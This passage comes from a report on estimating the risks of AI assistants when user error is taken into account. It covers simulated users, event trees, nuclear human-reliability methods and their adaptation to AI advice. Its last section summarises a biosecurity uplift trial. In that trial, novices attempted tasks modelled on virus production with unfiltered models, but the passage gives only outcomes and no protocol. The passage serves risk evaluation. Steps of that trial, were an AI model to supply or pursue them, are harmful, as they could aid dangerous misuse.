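*PersonaChatBench* (2026) holds a patient's clinical facts fixed while varying traits such as patience, trust and willingness to volunteer information, so a difference in the outcome must come from how the patient communicates.

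A simulated user's behaviour depends heavily on its instructions. *ReIn* (2026) reproduces the prompt from τ-bench, a widely used set of customer-service tasks. The prompt instructs the model to write one message at a time, reveal only what the current step needs, and never invent a missing detail such as an order number. None of these rules makes the simulated user misread an answer or forget a fact it holds. By default, models also write unlike most people. Early simulated users in *VERA-MH* (2026), a test of mental health chatbots, wrote several grammatical paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely. The developers had to instruct them to give up when the conversation stopped being useful.

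Scorers make errors too. τ-bench's scorer checks whether the shop's or airline's database ends up exactly as expected. When real people did the tasks, they considered 70.6% of the conversations it scored as failures to be successful. Some had probably found another acceptable solution, but others may have left believing they had been refunded when they hadn't, a user error that a satisfaction survey would miss.

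### Simulated patients in the Oxford trial

Bean and colleagues repeated their medical trial with GPT-4o in place of the participants. They told it that it was a patient with no medical knowledge and should use lay terms, keep its messages short and not make up symptoms. It went through each of the ten scenarios ten times with each of the three assistants, making 300 conversations.

| | Assistant alone | With simulated patients | With real participants |
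|---|---|---|---|
| Names a relevant condition | 94.9% | 60.7% | under 34.5% |
| Chooses the right level of care | 56.3% | 57.3% | under 44.2% |

The simulation reproduced a little over half of the drop from the assistants' own score for naming conditions, and none of the drop for the level of care.

The simulated patients also hardly varied. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and assistant, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did. Repeating each combination ten times therefore added little information, and the 300 conversations contain far less than 300 people would have provided.

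A simulator could get the averages wrong and still be useful if it showed which scenarios people find hardest. Bean and colleagues checked this by plotting human scores against simulated ones. A faithful simulator would give a slope close to 1, or somewhat less because ten runs give a noisy score. For the level of care, the slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33, so when simulated patients scored 30 points higher on one scenario than another, people scored only 6 to 10 points higher. For naming conditions, the slopes were between −0.17 and −0.01, so the simulated scores did not predict the human ones. These slopes are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios per assistant, but even the highest upper bound of the uncertainty ranges is only about 0.6.

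### 451 people and 31 simulators

The largest comparison suggests that more capable models are not reliably better at simulating users, though a model newer than GPT-4o might play a patient better. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in τ-bench's 165 airline and retail tasks, then ran the same tasks and the same agent with 31 simulators.

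Each simulator received a score out of 100 for its resemblance to people. The score averages six measures: writing style, how the user gives information, how the user seeks clarification, reactions to errors, the agent's success rate, and the ratings given afterwards. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

In one task, a customer had to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the human customer typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", and later could not say which order it was. The conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the customer, answered in full sentences, confirmed the order number as soon as the agent found it, asked for the refund through PayPal, and finished in three turns. Across all tasks, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's.

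This cooperation makes the agent's job easier. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators, so a developer who relied on the most lenient simulator would expect about 22 failures per 100 conversations but see about 36 with real people.

Programming tasks show a similar pattern. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes a real user who complained that a program was "just like not updating". In a replay of the session, a simulated user identified the faulty line of code and told the agent how to fix it. That simulator put code in its messages 3.46 times as often as real users did.

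Prompting a simulated user to behave more realistically can make it less like a real one. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and push back, and its score for overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The share of its messages with polite phrases fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%, but the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%. They tried only one such prompt, on 50 tasks, so a better one may exist.

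The human data are also limited because the participants were role-playing. Someone who has really lost money on a flight may be even less patient.

### Which people does a simulator resemble?

The choice of simulating model can also change an agent's score. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) changed only the model playing the customer, and the agent's success rate on τ-bench's retail tasks ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer could mistake a gap of that size for an improvement in the agent.

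Scores are not always so sensitive to the choice of simulating model. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), where the simulated user helps an agent that uses apps, the agent's scores had a standard deviation of only about two points across simulating models. But simulators that produce similar scores can still differ from real people.

Seshadri and colleagues then recruited people in four countries to do 18 of the retail tasks. They divided the tasks by difficulty into six groups of three, from tasks the agent had always failed with simulated users to tasks it had always completed. For each group, they measured the gap between the agent's success rates with people and with simulated users. The last column shows the average size of these gaps, regardless of direction.

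| Participants aged 18–34 | Agent's success rate | Average gap from simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 points |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| US, African American English | 41.0% | 18.9 points |

The differences in success between countries could be due to chance, but the difference between the American dialects is well established. Across all ages, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American English. Simulation was also less accurate for speakers of African American English, with an average gap of 20.3 points, compared with 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English.

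Part of every gap is probably a statistical artefact. Tasks chosen because the agent failed five times in a row tend to go better on later attempts, whoever the user is. That may help explain why the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans on tasks it had never completed with simulated users. This effect does not explain the difference between dialects, because everyone had tasks from the same pool.

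Conversations with people also failed for different reasons than those with simulated users. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failures of each kind and blamed the user alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulated users. A developer who relied on the simulations would spend too much effort on the agent's own mistakes and too little on helping users avoid theirs.

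### Why matching the average is not enough

The simulated success rates in the 18 tasks average 50% by design, almost the same as the 50.6% for speakers of Standard American English. The simulator was wrong by an average of 11.7 points at each level of difficulty, but its overestimates and underestimates cancelled out, so it would look excellent to anyone comparing only those two figures.

A simulated user with typical habits will not reveal dangers that arise only from less common mistakes. An assistant might be safe for most people but dangerous for the few who forget to mention that they take warfarin. If the simulated user always mentions its medicines, even a million conversations will not expose that danger.

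In *The Average Patient* (2026), seventeen models filled in psychiatric questionnaires as patients with a given severity of illness. The simulated patients varied 1.5 to 11 times less than real respondents with the same total score. On a nine-question depression form, real people with high scores answered "not at all" to 10–15% of the questions, because even a severely depressed person may sleep well. The models did so for at most 4.5%, so testing a chatbot on these simulated patients would rarely show whether it can recognise that a symptom is absent.

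The simulated patients varied little because the prompt specified only one of four severities and the models answered each prompt almost the same way every time. Naming one of four severities carries at most two bits of information, enough to tell four patients apart, so any further variety had to come from randomness in the models' answers.

Adding random noise makes the simulated patients as varied as real ones, but it scrambles which symptoms occur together. The same problem would affect an estimate of user error. In the earlier warfarin example, a simulator could match the average rates of omitting the drug and skimming past the warning, but if it drew the two errors independently, it would find only half of the patients who are at risk.

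Using several simulators helps only if they behave differently. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, sorted real and simulated conversations into 500 types of user behaviour and compared how common each type was, using a measure that is zero when two groups behave identically. For coding tasks, two groups of real users differed by 0.028, while the best of 24 simulators differed from real users by 0.246. Combining two simulators that behaved differently narrowed the gap. But most of the 24 behaved much like one another, so a developer who gets the same result from five of them may learn little more than from one.

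### Training on real users' messages

Training simulators on what people actually typed can make them more realistic. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) trained a simulator on WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and chatbots. They then trained it further by rewarding it for conveying its whole goal and for fooling a detector trained to tell its messages from human ones. They retrained the detector every 25 steps because the simulator quickly learned to exploit a fixed one.

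A conversation counted as valid if it covered at least 80% of the goal, ended properly, avoided faults such as copying out the instructions, and passed as human on at least one of three detectors. The resulting simulator, UserLM-2.0, produced valid conversations 46.2% of the time, compared with 80.2% for real users and 6.7% for GPT-5.6-Sol instructed to act as a user. UserLM-2.0's rate fell to 12.6% for goals with seven parts.

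This makes simulated users sound much more realistic, but it does little to help estimate what real users leave out. Gul and colleagues inferred each user's goal from the conversation itself, so the goal excludes any fact the user never mentioned. They also rewarded the simulator for leaving nothing out. A simulator can learn from chat logs to be terse and to reveal information slowly, but it can't learn from them what a person should have said and didn't.

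Simulators trained on chat logs may also work poorly in other settings. UserLM-8B, an earlier model of this type, was among the closest to real users in Mehri and colleagues' comparison, which used the same collection of chats. But on τ-bench it scored only 62.0 for resemblance to people, and it sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent.

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small assistant with different user simulators and had 283 participants compare the results. Participants preferred the copy trained with a simulator built from real messages to the original assistant 58% of the time. They preferred the copy trained with a role-playing model 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. Realistic simulated users therefore seem to help build a better assistant, but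 the experiment measured people's preferences, not their mistakes.

### Setting the error rate by hand

Another approach is to write the errors into the simulation. *VeriSim* (2026) adds set amounts of noise to what simulated patients tell a medical model. One model's diagnostic accuracy fell from 78.4% to 62.8%, and a smaller model's fell from 64.2% to 41.8%. *DischargeBench* (2026) gives simulated hospital patients set levels of recall and health literacy. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) makes simulated users wander off the subject or ask for services that don't exist.

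The checks on these simulated patients were mostly opinions. Evaluators gave VeriSim's conversations 4.05 out of 5 for realism, and two emergency doctors rated 48 of DischargeBench's patients. A doctor can tell from a transcript whether a forgetful patient is believable, but not whether 10% or 40% of real patients would forget the same thing.

Simulation can't establish the omission rate, which has to be measured in real users. The Oxford transcripts are consistent with a rate between about 15% and 49%. A developer could run a simulation at both ends of that range and check whether the assistant stays safe even at the higher rate. Comparing the two results would show how much the omission rate matters.

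*The Average Patient* tests a variation on this idea, in which a model puts a real person's symptom profile into words. This restored half to two thirds of the missing variety in interviews. For the warfarin case, a developer could record which facts real patients mention and have each simulated patient mention the same facts as one real patient. This would also preserve the links between errors.

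### Limiting memory and attention

Cognitive models are meant to produce human errors by giving the simulator human limits. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026) compared language models with people on ten memory tasks. The models remembered far more than people did, and telling them to act like someone with a limited memory generally didn't fix this. Forcing a model to summarise everything into four slots, about the number of items a person can hold in mind, brought it closer to people. In a teaching exercise, simulators with more humanlike memories were also better at showing how to present information to real learners.

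*"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) proposes a similar small store to imitate a child's reading comprehension. *COGENT* (2026) simulates people using a desktop computer, with separate components for perception, memory, the user's current state and choosing actions.

Memory explains only some of the errors that matter, and others come from inattention. The man with the sore knee might stop reading at the name of the drug, and a tired programmer might approve the fiftieth request without looking at it. A modeller could make the simulated user read less of each message as the conversation goes on, but would need data from people, such as eye-tracking or the approval rates in Anthropic's experiment, to decide how much less.

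### What simulation is good for now

Simulation is well suited to screening. *SIM-UT* (2026) used it to compare versions of three medical triage chatbots built on different language models. A developer with ten versions of an assistant could drop those that never ask about other medicines and test the best two or three with people. Simulation is also safer for early tests in which a bad answer could hurt someone, such as a person in a mental health crisis.

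A failure in simulation is worth investigating, though the simulated user may have caused it, and a pass is weaker evidence. *Synthetic Cognitive Walkthrough* (2025) found that a language model was good at navigating mobile apps but poor at imitating how people do it, and still considered the model useful for spotting where people might get stuck.

Cost may not be a strong reason to avoid human trials. No human study can match UserLM-2.0's price of about 11 cents for 100 valid conversations, but the 1,298 participants in the Oxford trial received only about £2,900 in total. Recruiting people with a particular illness or job would cost more.

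A developer would have to check simulation against people before relying on it for more than screening. Zhou and colleagues suggest running all the tasks in simulation and having people repeat a smaller set that covers every subject and level of difficulty, then reporting whether the ranking of the agents stays the same. They also advise testing the simulator on human conversations that were not used to build it. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) recommends using recent conversations from the field where the assistant will work.

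A simulator meant to estimate risk should pass harder tests. It should reproduce how often each main group of users makes each error and how often errors occur together. It should also predict the effect of a change that its data does not cover. For example, if moving the warfarin warning to the top of the answer halves the number of real users who miss it, simulated users should also miss it about half as often.

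Checking a simulator against real users is practical for common errors. About 250 people are enough to measure a 20% omission rate to within five percentage points. For an error that occurs once in 1,000 conversations, a developer would need thousands of people to check the simulator, and by then would have measured the error rate directly.

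## What would a risk estimate that includes user error look like?

Suppose a company is about to release a health assistant to the public. The assistant answers 95% of benchmark questions correctly, and a mistake could be dangerous in one of every 50 consultations. Based on the benchmark alone, the company would expect 1,000 unsafe decisions per million consultations. Including users' errors raises the estimate to about 11,000, and making the assistant perfect would lower this estimate by only about 1%.

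These figures illustrate the method and are not a forecast for any real product. The share of dangerous consultations is invented, and the rates of user error come from experiments that each only partly resemble a health consultation.

### Defining the harm and the users

The NRC has analysts define where a human action begins and ends and what counts as success, because different definitions can give different error probabilities for what looks like the same action. Here, a consultation begins when the user types a question and ends when they act or decide not to. It fails if they make an unsafe decision, meaning one that a doctor who knew all the facts would expect to risk serious injury, such as taking ibuprofen with warfarin or staying at home with a bleed on the brain. There would be fewer injuries than unsafe decisions, since some people take the wrong tablets and come to no harm.

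Next, the analyst needs to know who asks what. Software engineers call this the operational profile, a probability distribution over the inputs that a program receives in actual use. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmarks cannot measure reliability without an operational profile. A benchmark's designers choose its mix of questions, and that mix may be quite different from what users ask.

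An invented profile for the health assistant might look like this:

| Kind of question | Consultations per million | Share that are dangerous | Dangerous consultations |
|---|---|---|---|
| General health information | 600,000 | 0.5% | 3,000 |
| Choosing or taking a medicine | 250,000 | 2% | 5,000 |
| New symptoms | 150,000 | 8% | 12,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 2% | 20,000 |

If questions about new symptoms doubled and general questions fell by the same number, dangerous consultations would rise from 20,000 to 31,250, a 56% increase in risk with no change in the assistant.

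A developer could fill in the second column from its chat logs. The third column is harder, because the logs don't show what users left out. A question about knee pain from someone on warfarin looks the same as one from someone who takes no medication. The developer would have to survey users or compare the questions with prescription statistics.

It would also have too few test results for many kinds of question. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues deal with this by sorting questions into broad domains and narrower subdomains. Results in one subdomain inform the estimate for its neighbours, so the developer could learn something about other heart medicines from tests on blood thinners. The developer weights each subdomain by how often people ask about it.

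### Two routes to an unsafe decision

The event tree for a dangerous consultation needs six values.

| Branch | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| User leaves out the decisive fact | 0.30 | 9 of 30 transcripts in the Oxford trial |
| Assistant is right when it has the fact | 0.95 | Oxford models working alone |
| Assistant is right without the fact | 0 | Assumption |
| User accepts a wrong answer | 0.70 | Conversations in Jones and colleagues' experiments |
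| User loses a right answer | 0.50 | Oxford trial, which gives a minimum of 0.47 for GPT-4o |
| User notices the mistake in time | 0 | No credit for recovery |

The third value is pessimistic, since an assistant can sometimes guess or ask, but it fits the Oxford results. The first three values imply that the right answer appears in 0.70 × 0.95 = 66.5% of conversations, which is close to the trial's figures for GPT-4o and Llama 3 but below its figure for Command R+.

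The last value follows the NRC's criteria for crediting recovery, which require a way to recover from the error, a sign that something is wrong, a person responsible for watching for that sign, and enough time to act. The man with the sore knee might see bruises in time, but nobody is responsible for watching for them.

Three paths end in an unsafe decision:

- The user leaves out the fact and accepts the wrong answer that results: 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21.
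- The user gives the fact, the assistant is wrong anyway, and the user accepts its answer: 0.70 × 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.0245.
- The user gives the fact, gets the right answer and loses it, by overlooking it, rejecting it or choosing another suggestion: 0.70 × 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.3325.

The total risk is 0.567, or 11,340 unsafe decisions in 20,000 dangerous consultations. Users accept a wrong answer in 4,690 of the unsafe cases and fail to act on a right one in the other 6,650. Only 490 of the unsafe cases begin with the kind of mistake a benchmark would detect.

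The value of 0.50 for lost answers is probably too high here, because it describes people who failed to name an illness, and some of them would still have called an ambulance. On the other hand, the tree counts everyone who rejects a wrong answer as safe, although some would then make a bad decision of their own.

The assistant did not cause all 11,340 failures. In the Oxford trial, at least 52% of people without an assistant also failed to name a relevant illness. If they are a fair guide, about 10,400 of the same 20,000 people would have failed anyway. The two figures are too uncertain to show whether this assistant does net harm, but a developer that reported only the 11,340 would make its product look far more dangerous than it is.

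### When better accuracy barely matters

The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Wrong answer accepted | Right answer lost | Unsafe decisions per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,690 | 6,650 | 11,340 |
| Assistant right 99% of the time | 4,298 | 6,930 | 11,228 |
| Assistant always right | 4,200 | 7,000 | 11,200 |
| Half as many users leave out the fact | 2,695 | 8,075 | 10,770 |
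| Half as many accept a wrong answer | 2,345 | 6,650 | 8,995 |
| Half as many lose a right answer | 4,690 | 3,325 | 8,015 |

Raising accuracy from 95% to 99% removes four fifths of the assistant's own errors, so a developer looking only at the benchmark would expect unsafe decisions to fall from 1,000 to 200. The estimate that includes user error falls by 112, or 1%. Better accuracy doesn't help the 30% of users who leave out the decisive fact. For the others, each extra right answer lowers the chance of an unsafe decision from 70% to 50%, because half of the users who get a right answer fail to use it.

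Helping users describe their problem improves outcomes less than hoped for the same reason. The assistant gives more right answers, but users then fail to act on half of them. The developer gains most by making right answers easier to recognise and use.

This result holds even if some people who reject a wrong answer still make an unsafe decision. If half of them do, the total rises to 12,345, and a perfect assistant would lower it by only 2%.

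Accuracy would matter much more if users made fewer errors. If only 5% left out the decisive fact and only 5% lost a right answer, there would be about 2,270 unsafe decisions, and perfect accuracy would cut them by 27%. An assistant for doctors might come closer to this situation than one for the public.

Under this estimate, a well-meant warning could also backfire. Suppose a notice makes everyone more sceptical, so that acceptance of wrong answers falls from 70% to 60% and the loss of right answers rises from 50% to 60%. Unsafe decisions would increase to 12,000, because these consultations produce about twice as many right answers as wrong ones.

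### When the user and the assistant fail together

So far, the tree gives everyone the same 70% chance of accepting a wrong answer. But people who don't mention their warfarin because they don't know it matters are also unlikely to notice that ibuprofen is a bad suggestion. If 90% of those who don't mention warfarin accept the wrong answer, the total rises from 11,340 to 12,540.

Ignoring dependence between the user's errors and the assistant's can make an assistant look like a much better safeguard than it is. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) criticises a test of laboratory safety that deemed models unsafe for scoring below 70% at spotting hazards. A researcher who spots 80% of hazards still benefits from an assistant that spots 70%, because an accident requires both to miss the same hazard. Radpour multiplies the two miss rates, 20% and 30%, to get 6%, which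 is correct only if the misses are independent.

That is right only if the user and the assistant err independently. Radpour acknowledges that their errors become correlated when people defer to the assistant but does not quantify the correlation, which can be done with the dependence formulas in THERP.

| Dependence | User misses a hazard the assistant missed | Both miss it | Both miss it, with the user first |
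|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 20% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Low | 24% | 7.2% | 6.7% |
| Moderate | 31% | 9.4% | 8.0% |
| High | 60% | 18% | 13% |
| Complete | 100% | 30% | 20% |

The third column treats the assistant's failure as the first and the user's as the second, which fits a user who reads the assistant's list before looking around. The last column reverses the order. The results differ because THERP adjusts only the probability of the second failure, so an analyst has to consider who checks first.

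If the assistant lists hazards first and the researcher stops looking and depends completely on that list, the pair misses 30% of hazards, more than the 20% the researcher would miss alone.

The tutoring study gives an idea of how strong the dependence can be. Trained tutors who hadn't seen GPT-4's verdicts erred 25% of the time where GPT-4 was right and 52% where it was wrong, which is a degree of dependence of 0.36 on THERP's scale. Tutors who saw the verdicts erred 21% and 66% of the time, which is a degree of dependence of 0.57, above the level that THERP calls high.

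In the laboratory, 0.36 would mean that the researcher and the assistant both miss 15% of hazards. At 0.57 they would both miss 20%, and the assistant would add almost no benefit. These figures are rough, because judging a tutor's praise is a different task from spotting a chemical hazard, but they suggest that the researcher should look for hazards before reading the assistant's list.

The 6% figure also assumes that the researcher heeds every correct warning. If people ignore 19% of correct advice, as in Jones and colleagues' conversations, the researcher and the assistant would together miss 8.7% of hazards even if their errors were independent. Radpour cites a clinical study in which AI support cut diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%, which is good evidence that it can help. But these figures don't show whether the doctors' and the AI's errors were independent.

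Engineers are still working out what makes one failure lead to another, an effect they call dependence. In an experiment with student reactor operators, Yang and Park found that dependence was 26 percentage points lower when two steps used different parts of the display. If something similar holds for assistants, checking an answer against the leaflet in the packet would be safer than asking the same chatbot whether it is sure. The finding is preliminary. Yang and Park also found, less intuitively, that dependence was 28 percentage points higher when the two steps required different kinds of thinking, possibly because those steps belonged to one continuous task.

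### How wide is the range?

Giving only a single figure of 11,340 would overstate how much anyone knows. The table below sets every input first to a favourable value and then to an unfavourable one. Most of the values come from the experiments, but the 0.60 is a guess because the Oxford figure for lost answers is only a minimum.

| Input | Favourable | Central | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| User leaves out the fact | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
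| Assistant is right when it has the fact | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| User accepts a wrong answer | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| User loses a right answer | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| **Unsafe decisions per million** | **4,600** | **11,300** | **15,200** |

The inputs are unlikely to all be at their best or worst at once. An analyst would normally use a computer to pick a random value for each input, calculate the result and repeat this thousands of times. If every value within a range is equally likely and the inputs vary independently, about nine in ten results should fall between roughly 6,500 and 13,000.

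However, the inputs may not vary independently. Trusting users accept more wrong answers but lose fewer right ones, and sceptical users do the opposite. With the other inputs at their central values, very trusting users, who accept 90% of wrong answers and lose 20% of right ones, would make about 8,700 unsafe decisions. Very sceptical users, who accept 38% of wrong answers and lose 60% of right ones, would make about 10,500. This range is much narrower because the two kinds of error partly offset each other.

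None of these ranges includes the uncertainty about the operational profile, which is even larger. If 0.5% of consultations were dangerous instead of 2%, the central estimate would be about 2,800, and if 5% were, it would be about 28,000. The comparisons between designs are less sensitive to this uncertainty. Perfect accuracy lowers the total by 1% whatever the share of dangerous consultations, as long as the other inputs stay the same.

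Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues prefer to express reliability as the probability of completing a given number of future tasks without a failure. At 11,340 unsafe decisions per million consultations, the probability that 100 consultations pass without one is (1 − 0.01134)¹⁰⁰, or 32%. This calculation assumes that the consultations are independent, so it doesn't apply to 100 consultations by the same person, which tend to go well or badly together. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues similarly limit their method to tasks that each start in a fresh chat.

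### Filling the user steps from nuclear tables

A developer that hasn't run its own experiments might take the user error rates from a published HRA method. IDHEAS-ECA is a reasonable candidate, since the NRC considers it feasible to use outside the nuclear industry. Its tables give a base probability for each unfavourable condition and a weight for inadequate training.

| User error | Conditions chosen | Base probability | With inadequate training | Measured |
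|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the decisive fact | Nothing indicates what matters (0.1), unfamiliar situation (0.012) | 0.11 | 0.20 (weight 1.8) | 0.30 |
| Loses a right answer | Conflicting key information (0.05), unfamiliar situation (0.1) | 0.145 | 0.44 (weight 3) | At least 0.47 |
| Accepts a wrong answer | Misleading key information (0.3), unfamiliar situation (0.1) | 0.37 | 1.11 (weight 3) | 0.38 to 0.90 |

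For the last error, the chance that at least one condition causes a failure is 1 − (0.7 × 0.9) = 0.37. That is close to the 0.38 for people who were confident of the right answer, but far below the 0.90 for people who were unsure, as users of a health assistant often are.

Multiplying the 0.37 probability that a user accepts a wrong answer by 3, to account for users' lack of medical training, gives 1.11, which is not a valid probability. Capping it at 1 would mean that every user accepts every wrong answer, and no experiment has found that.

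The tables were not designed for lay users such as patients. Their normal case is professional staff with adequate training, and their lowest error probability is what a supervised crew can achieve. A weight of 3 makes sense for a crew member who starts from a low error rate and is slightly less prepared than the rest, but it cannot describe the difference between a nuclear operator and a patient, who starts from a high error rate.

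There may also be some double counting. The NRC says that training for a particular scenario can make it familiar, so "unfamiliar situation" and "inadequate training" partly describe the same problem. It advises leaving out a condition that the base probability already covers. An analyst who left out training for this reason would avoid the impossible result but estimate only 3,600 unsafe decisions per million, less than a third of the estimate based on measured rates.

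Multiplying the odds instead of the probability, as SPAR-H does, changes 1.11 to a plausible 0.64. The same correction gives 0.18 for leaving out the fact and 0.34 for losing a right answer, bringing the total to about 8,100. However, IDHEAS-ECA does not include this correction. The only reason to trust it here is that it brings the total closer to the measurements, and a developer who has measurements does not need the tables.

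Analysts could also disagree about which conditions apply. Another analyst might describe several competing suggestions as "conflicting information, cues, or symptoms", which has a base probability of 0.1 instead of 0.05. With inadequate training, the probability of losing a right answer would then be 0.57 instead of 0.44. The person who filled in this table knew the measured rates, and anyone who knows them can choose conditions that give estimates close to them.

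The tables are still useful as a checklist of conditions that a developer could vary in an experiment, such as missing cues, misleading information and poor feedback.

### Extending the methods to work with AI

Several proposals would adapt HRA for nuclear operators who receive advice from an AI, starting with an event tree much like the one above. *psa integration* splits each decision into four outcomes according to whether the AI is right and whether the operator follows its advice. It treats following a wrong recommendation and overriding a right one as human errors, each with its own probability.

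*Report 5* examines how well three existing methods could account for AI recommendations. SPAR-H could include extra multipliers for the AI's reliability and the operator's trust, but its dependence rules link one human action to the next and don't allow for a recommendation in between. ATHEANA, another NRC method, is used to find situations that push people towards a particular error, so it could help identify cases where an AI's recommendation makes the wrong action look right. For a health assistant, these would include any question where the standard advice is dangerous for a minority, such as people on warfarin.

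In the NRC's manual for IDHEAS-ECA, the fifth function covers coordination between separate teams, and interaction within a crew belongs to the other four. *Report 5* misreads this function, which it calls "teamwork", as covering how crew members interact, and favours the method because the function could then treat the AI as one of them. An analyst could still place acceptance of a wrong answer under decisionmaking, as *Report 5* also suggests.

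*Report 5* uses only illustrative numbers because it identified no measurements from nuclear work with AI as of April 2026. It concludes that the AI's reliability and the operator's automation bias account for most of the uncertainty. In the health estimate, by contrast, the assistant's reliability hardly matters. The difference may come from the users, since a trained operator seldom omits a key reading or fails to use a correct recommendation, so more of the remaining risk comes from the AI being wrong.

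### Could a language model do the analysis?

A general-purpose assistant answers questions on thousands of subjects, and no developer could hire enough analysts to draw an event tree for each. Developers may therefore be tempted to have a language model draw the trees instead.

In *From Checklists to Chatbots*, Hildebrandt and Arigi (2025) tested this at Halden, the Norwegian town where the reactor simulator studies took place. They had Claude Opus 4.1 invent two accidents in which a steam generator tube bursts, one simple and one with several further failures, and then analyse both with IDHEAS-ECA. They gave the model no plant documents, so it had to rely on its training. Two experts in the method reviewed the result.

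The accidents were convincing. The model described realistic alarms, procedures and time limits, though some of its technical settings may have come from different plants. The analysis was much weaker:

- It skipped the narrative, timeline and task analysis that the method requires before anyone identifies errors.
- It listed six human failures where the experts would have had fewer. Cooling and depressurising the reactor, for instance, normally count as one action because each affects the other.
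- It mixed in terms from other methods, and used "teamwork" for the function that covers separate teams.
- It gave some conditions a positive effect, which IDHEAS-ECA does not allow.
- It named the "dominant failure modes" without having calculated any probabilities.

Hildebrandt and Arigi conclude that the model could help generate scenarios and prepare drafts, but that its analysis was unfit for safety-critical use. The test covered only one model and one analysis, with no human analyst for comparison. People also skip steps and disagree about how to divide a task. Claude Opus 4.1 is now well over a year old, and a current model given the manual might do much better.

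The test did not show whether a model can estimate error probabilities, because the analysis stopped before that step. *KRAIL* (2024) proposes a system for that step, which uses a language model to estimate base probabilities within the IDHEAS framework. For public assistants, it would have the same problem as the tables, because IDHEAS was designed for professionals.

A later paper, *Knowledge Requirements, Agentic Architectures, and Prompt Evolution for LLM-Supported Human Reliability Analysis* (Hildebrandt, 2026), proposes tighter control of the model. The analyst would divide the method into small steps and specify for each one what information the model needs, which sources it may use and what it must produce. If a necessary document were missing, the model would have to stop and request it. Every claim would carry a label such as "unsupported" or "analyst judgement required", and a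 person would approve each result before it went into the estimate. The paper illustrates the idea with an example but doesn't test it.

Those rules would require a model working on the health assistant to mark the 2% share of dangerous consultations as unsupported. Without them, it might supply a plausible figure that nobody questioned.

Human approval is a limited safeguard because the reviewer is also a user of an AI assistant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. Tracing a probability back to its source takes a lot of effort, so reviewers may leave wrong ones uncorrected. A developer could check its reviewers by planting a few false figures in the drafts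 and counting how many they catch.

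## How does user error change estimates of malicious misuse?

People who intend harm also describe problems badly, misread replies and trust wrong answers. These errors, which cause the harm in inadvertent misuse, can prevent it when the misuse is malicious. A model's score on a test of dangerous knowledge may therefore overstate what a beginner could do with its help. In the largest public laboratory trial so far, 5.2% of beginners with AI completed the main series of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

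### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience five tasks modelled on the steps of producing a virus. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so those filters cannot explain the result.

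All participants first had four hours of training in using AI. They then worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions, with no instructions and no list of the materials they needed. The staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used AI.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so, as did five of the 76 without it. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

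The trial was too small to settle the question because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The secondary results suggest that AI helped slightly. In the cell culture task (keeping cells alive and growing), 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. People with AI also finished about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. In an analysis added after the trial, they pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible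 range from 0.74 to 2.62.

Judging by the chat logs, the models gave usable instructions for growing cells but often gave wrong sequences and materials for a task that involved choosing DNA fragments. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than people without it, but their requests were correct about as often. In this task the models made the original mistakes, and beginners did not know enough to spot them.

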